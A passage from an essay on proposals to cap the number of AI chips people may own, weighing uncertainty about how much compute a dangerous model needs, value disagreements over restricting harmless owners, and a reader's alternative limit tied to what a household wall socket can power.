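Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Engineers could test how well gaming cards train large models, and researchers could measure how much computing power volunteers would contribute. The history of other industries could help show how often rules for large companies are later extended to ordinary people.

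The most important factual question is how much computing it takes to build a catastrophically dangerous model. If it takes 10^27 FLOP, a limit of 16 chips would burden many laboratories for little benefit. If it takes 10^24, even 16 chips might be too many. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the first clear evidence could come from a model that is already dangerous. People therefore have to decide whether they would rather risk a limit that is too strict or one that is too loose, and that depends partly on their values.

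Two people could agree that a cap would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and still disagree about whether to impose it. One might think the reduction easily justifies restricting a few thousand harmless owners, while the other might think a government has no right to restrict people who have done nothing dangerous in order to remove such a small risk.

One of Alexander's readers said he could accept limits only on hardware that an ordinary American wall socket cannot power. A standard 15-amp socket supplies up to 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s at 700 watts each. His limit would allow more computing every year as chips became more efficient, but MIRI's would stay the same or fall as training methods improved. He wants to protect what a person may do at home, while MIRI wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a superintelligence, so better measurements would not resolve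 their disagreement.
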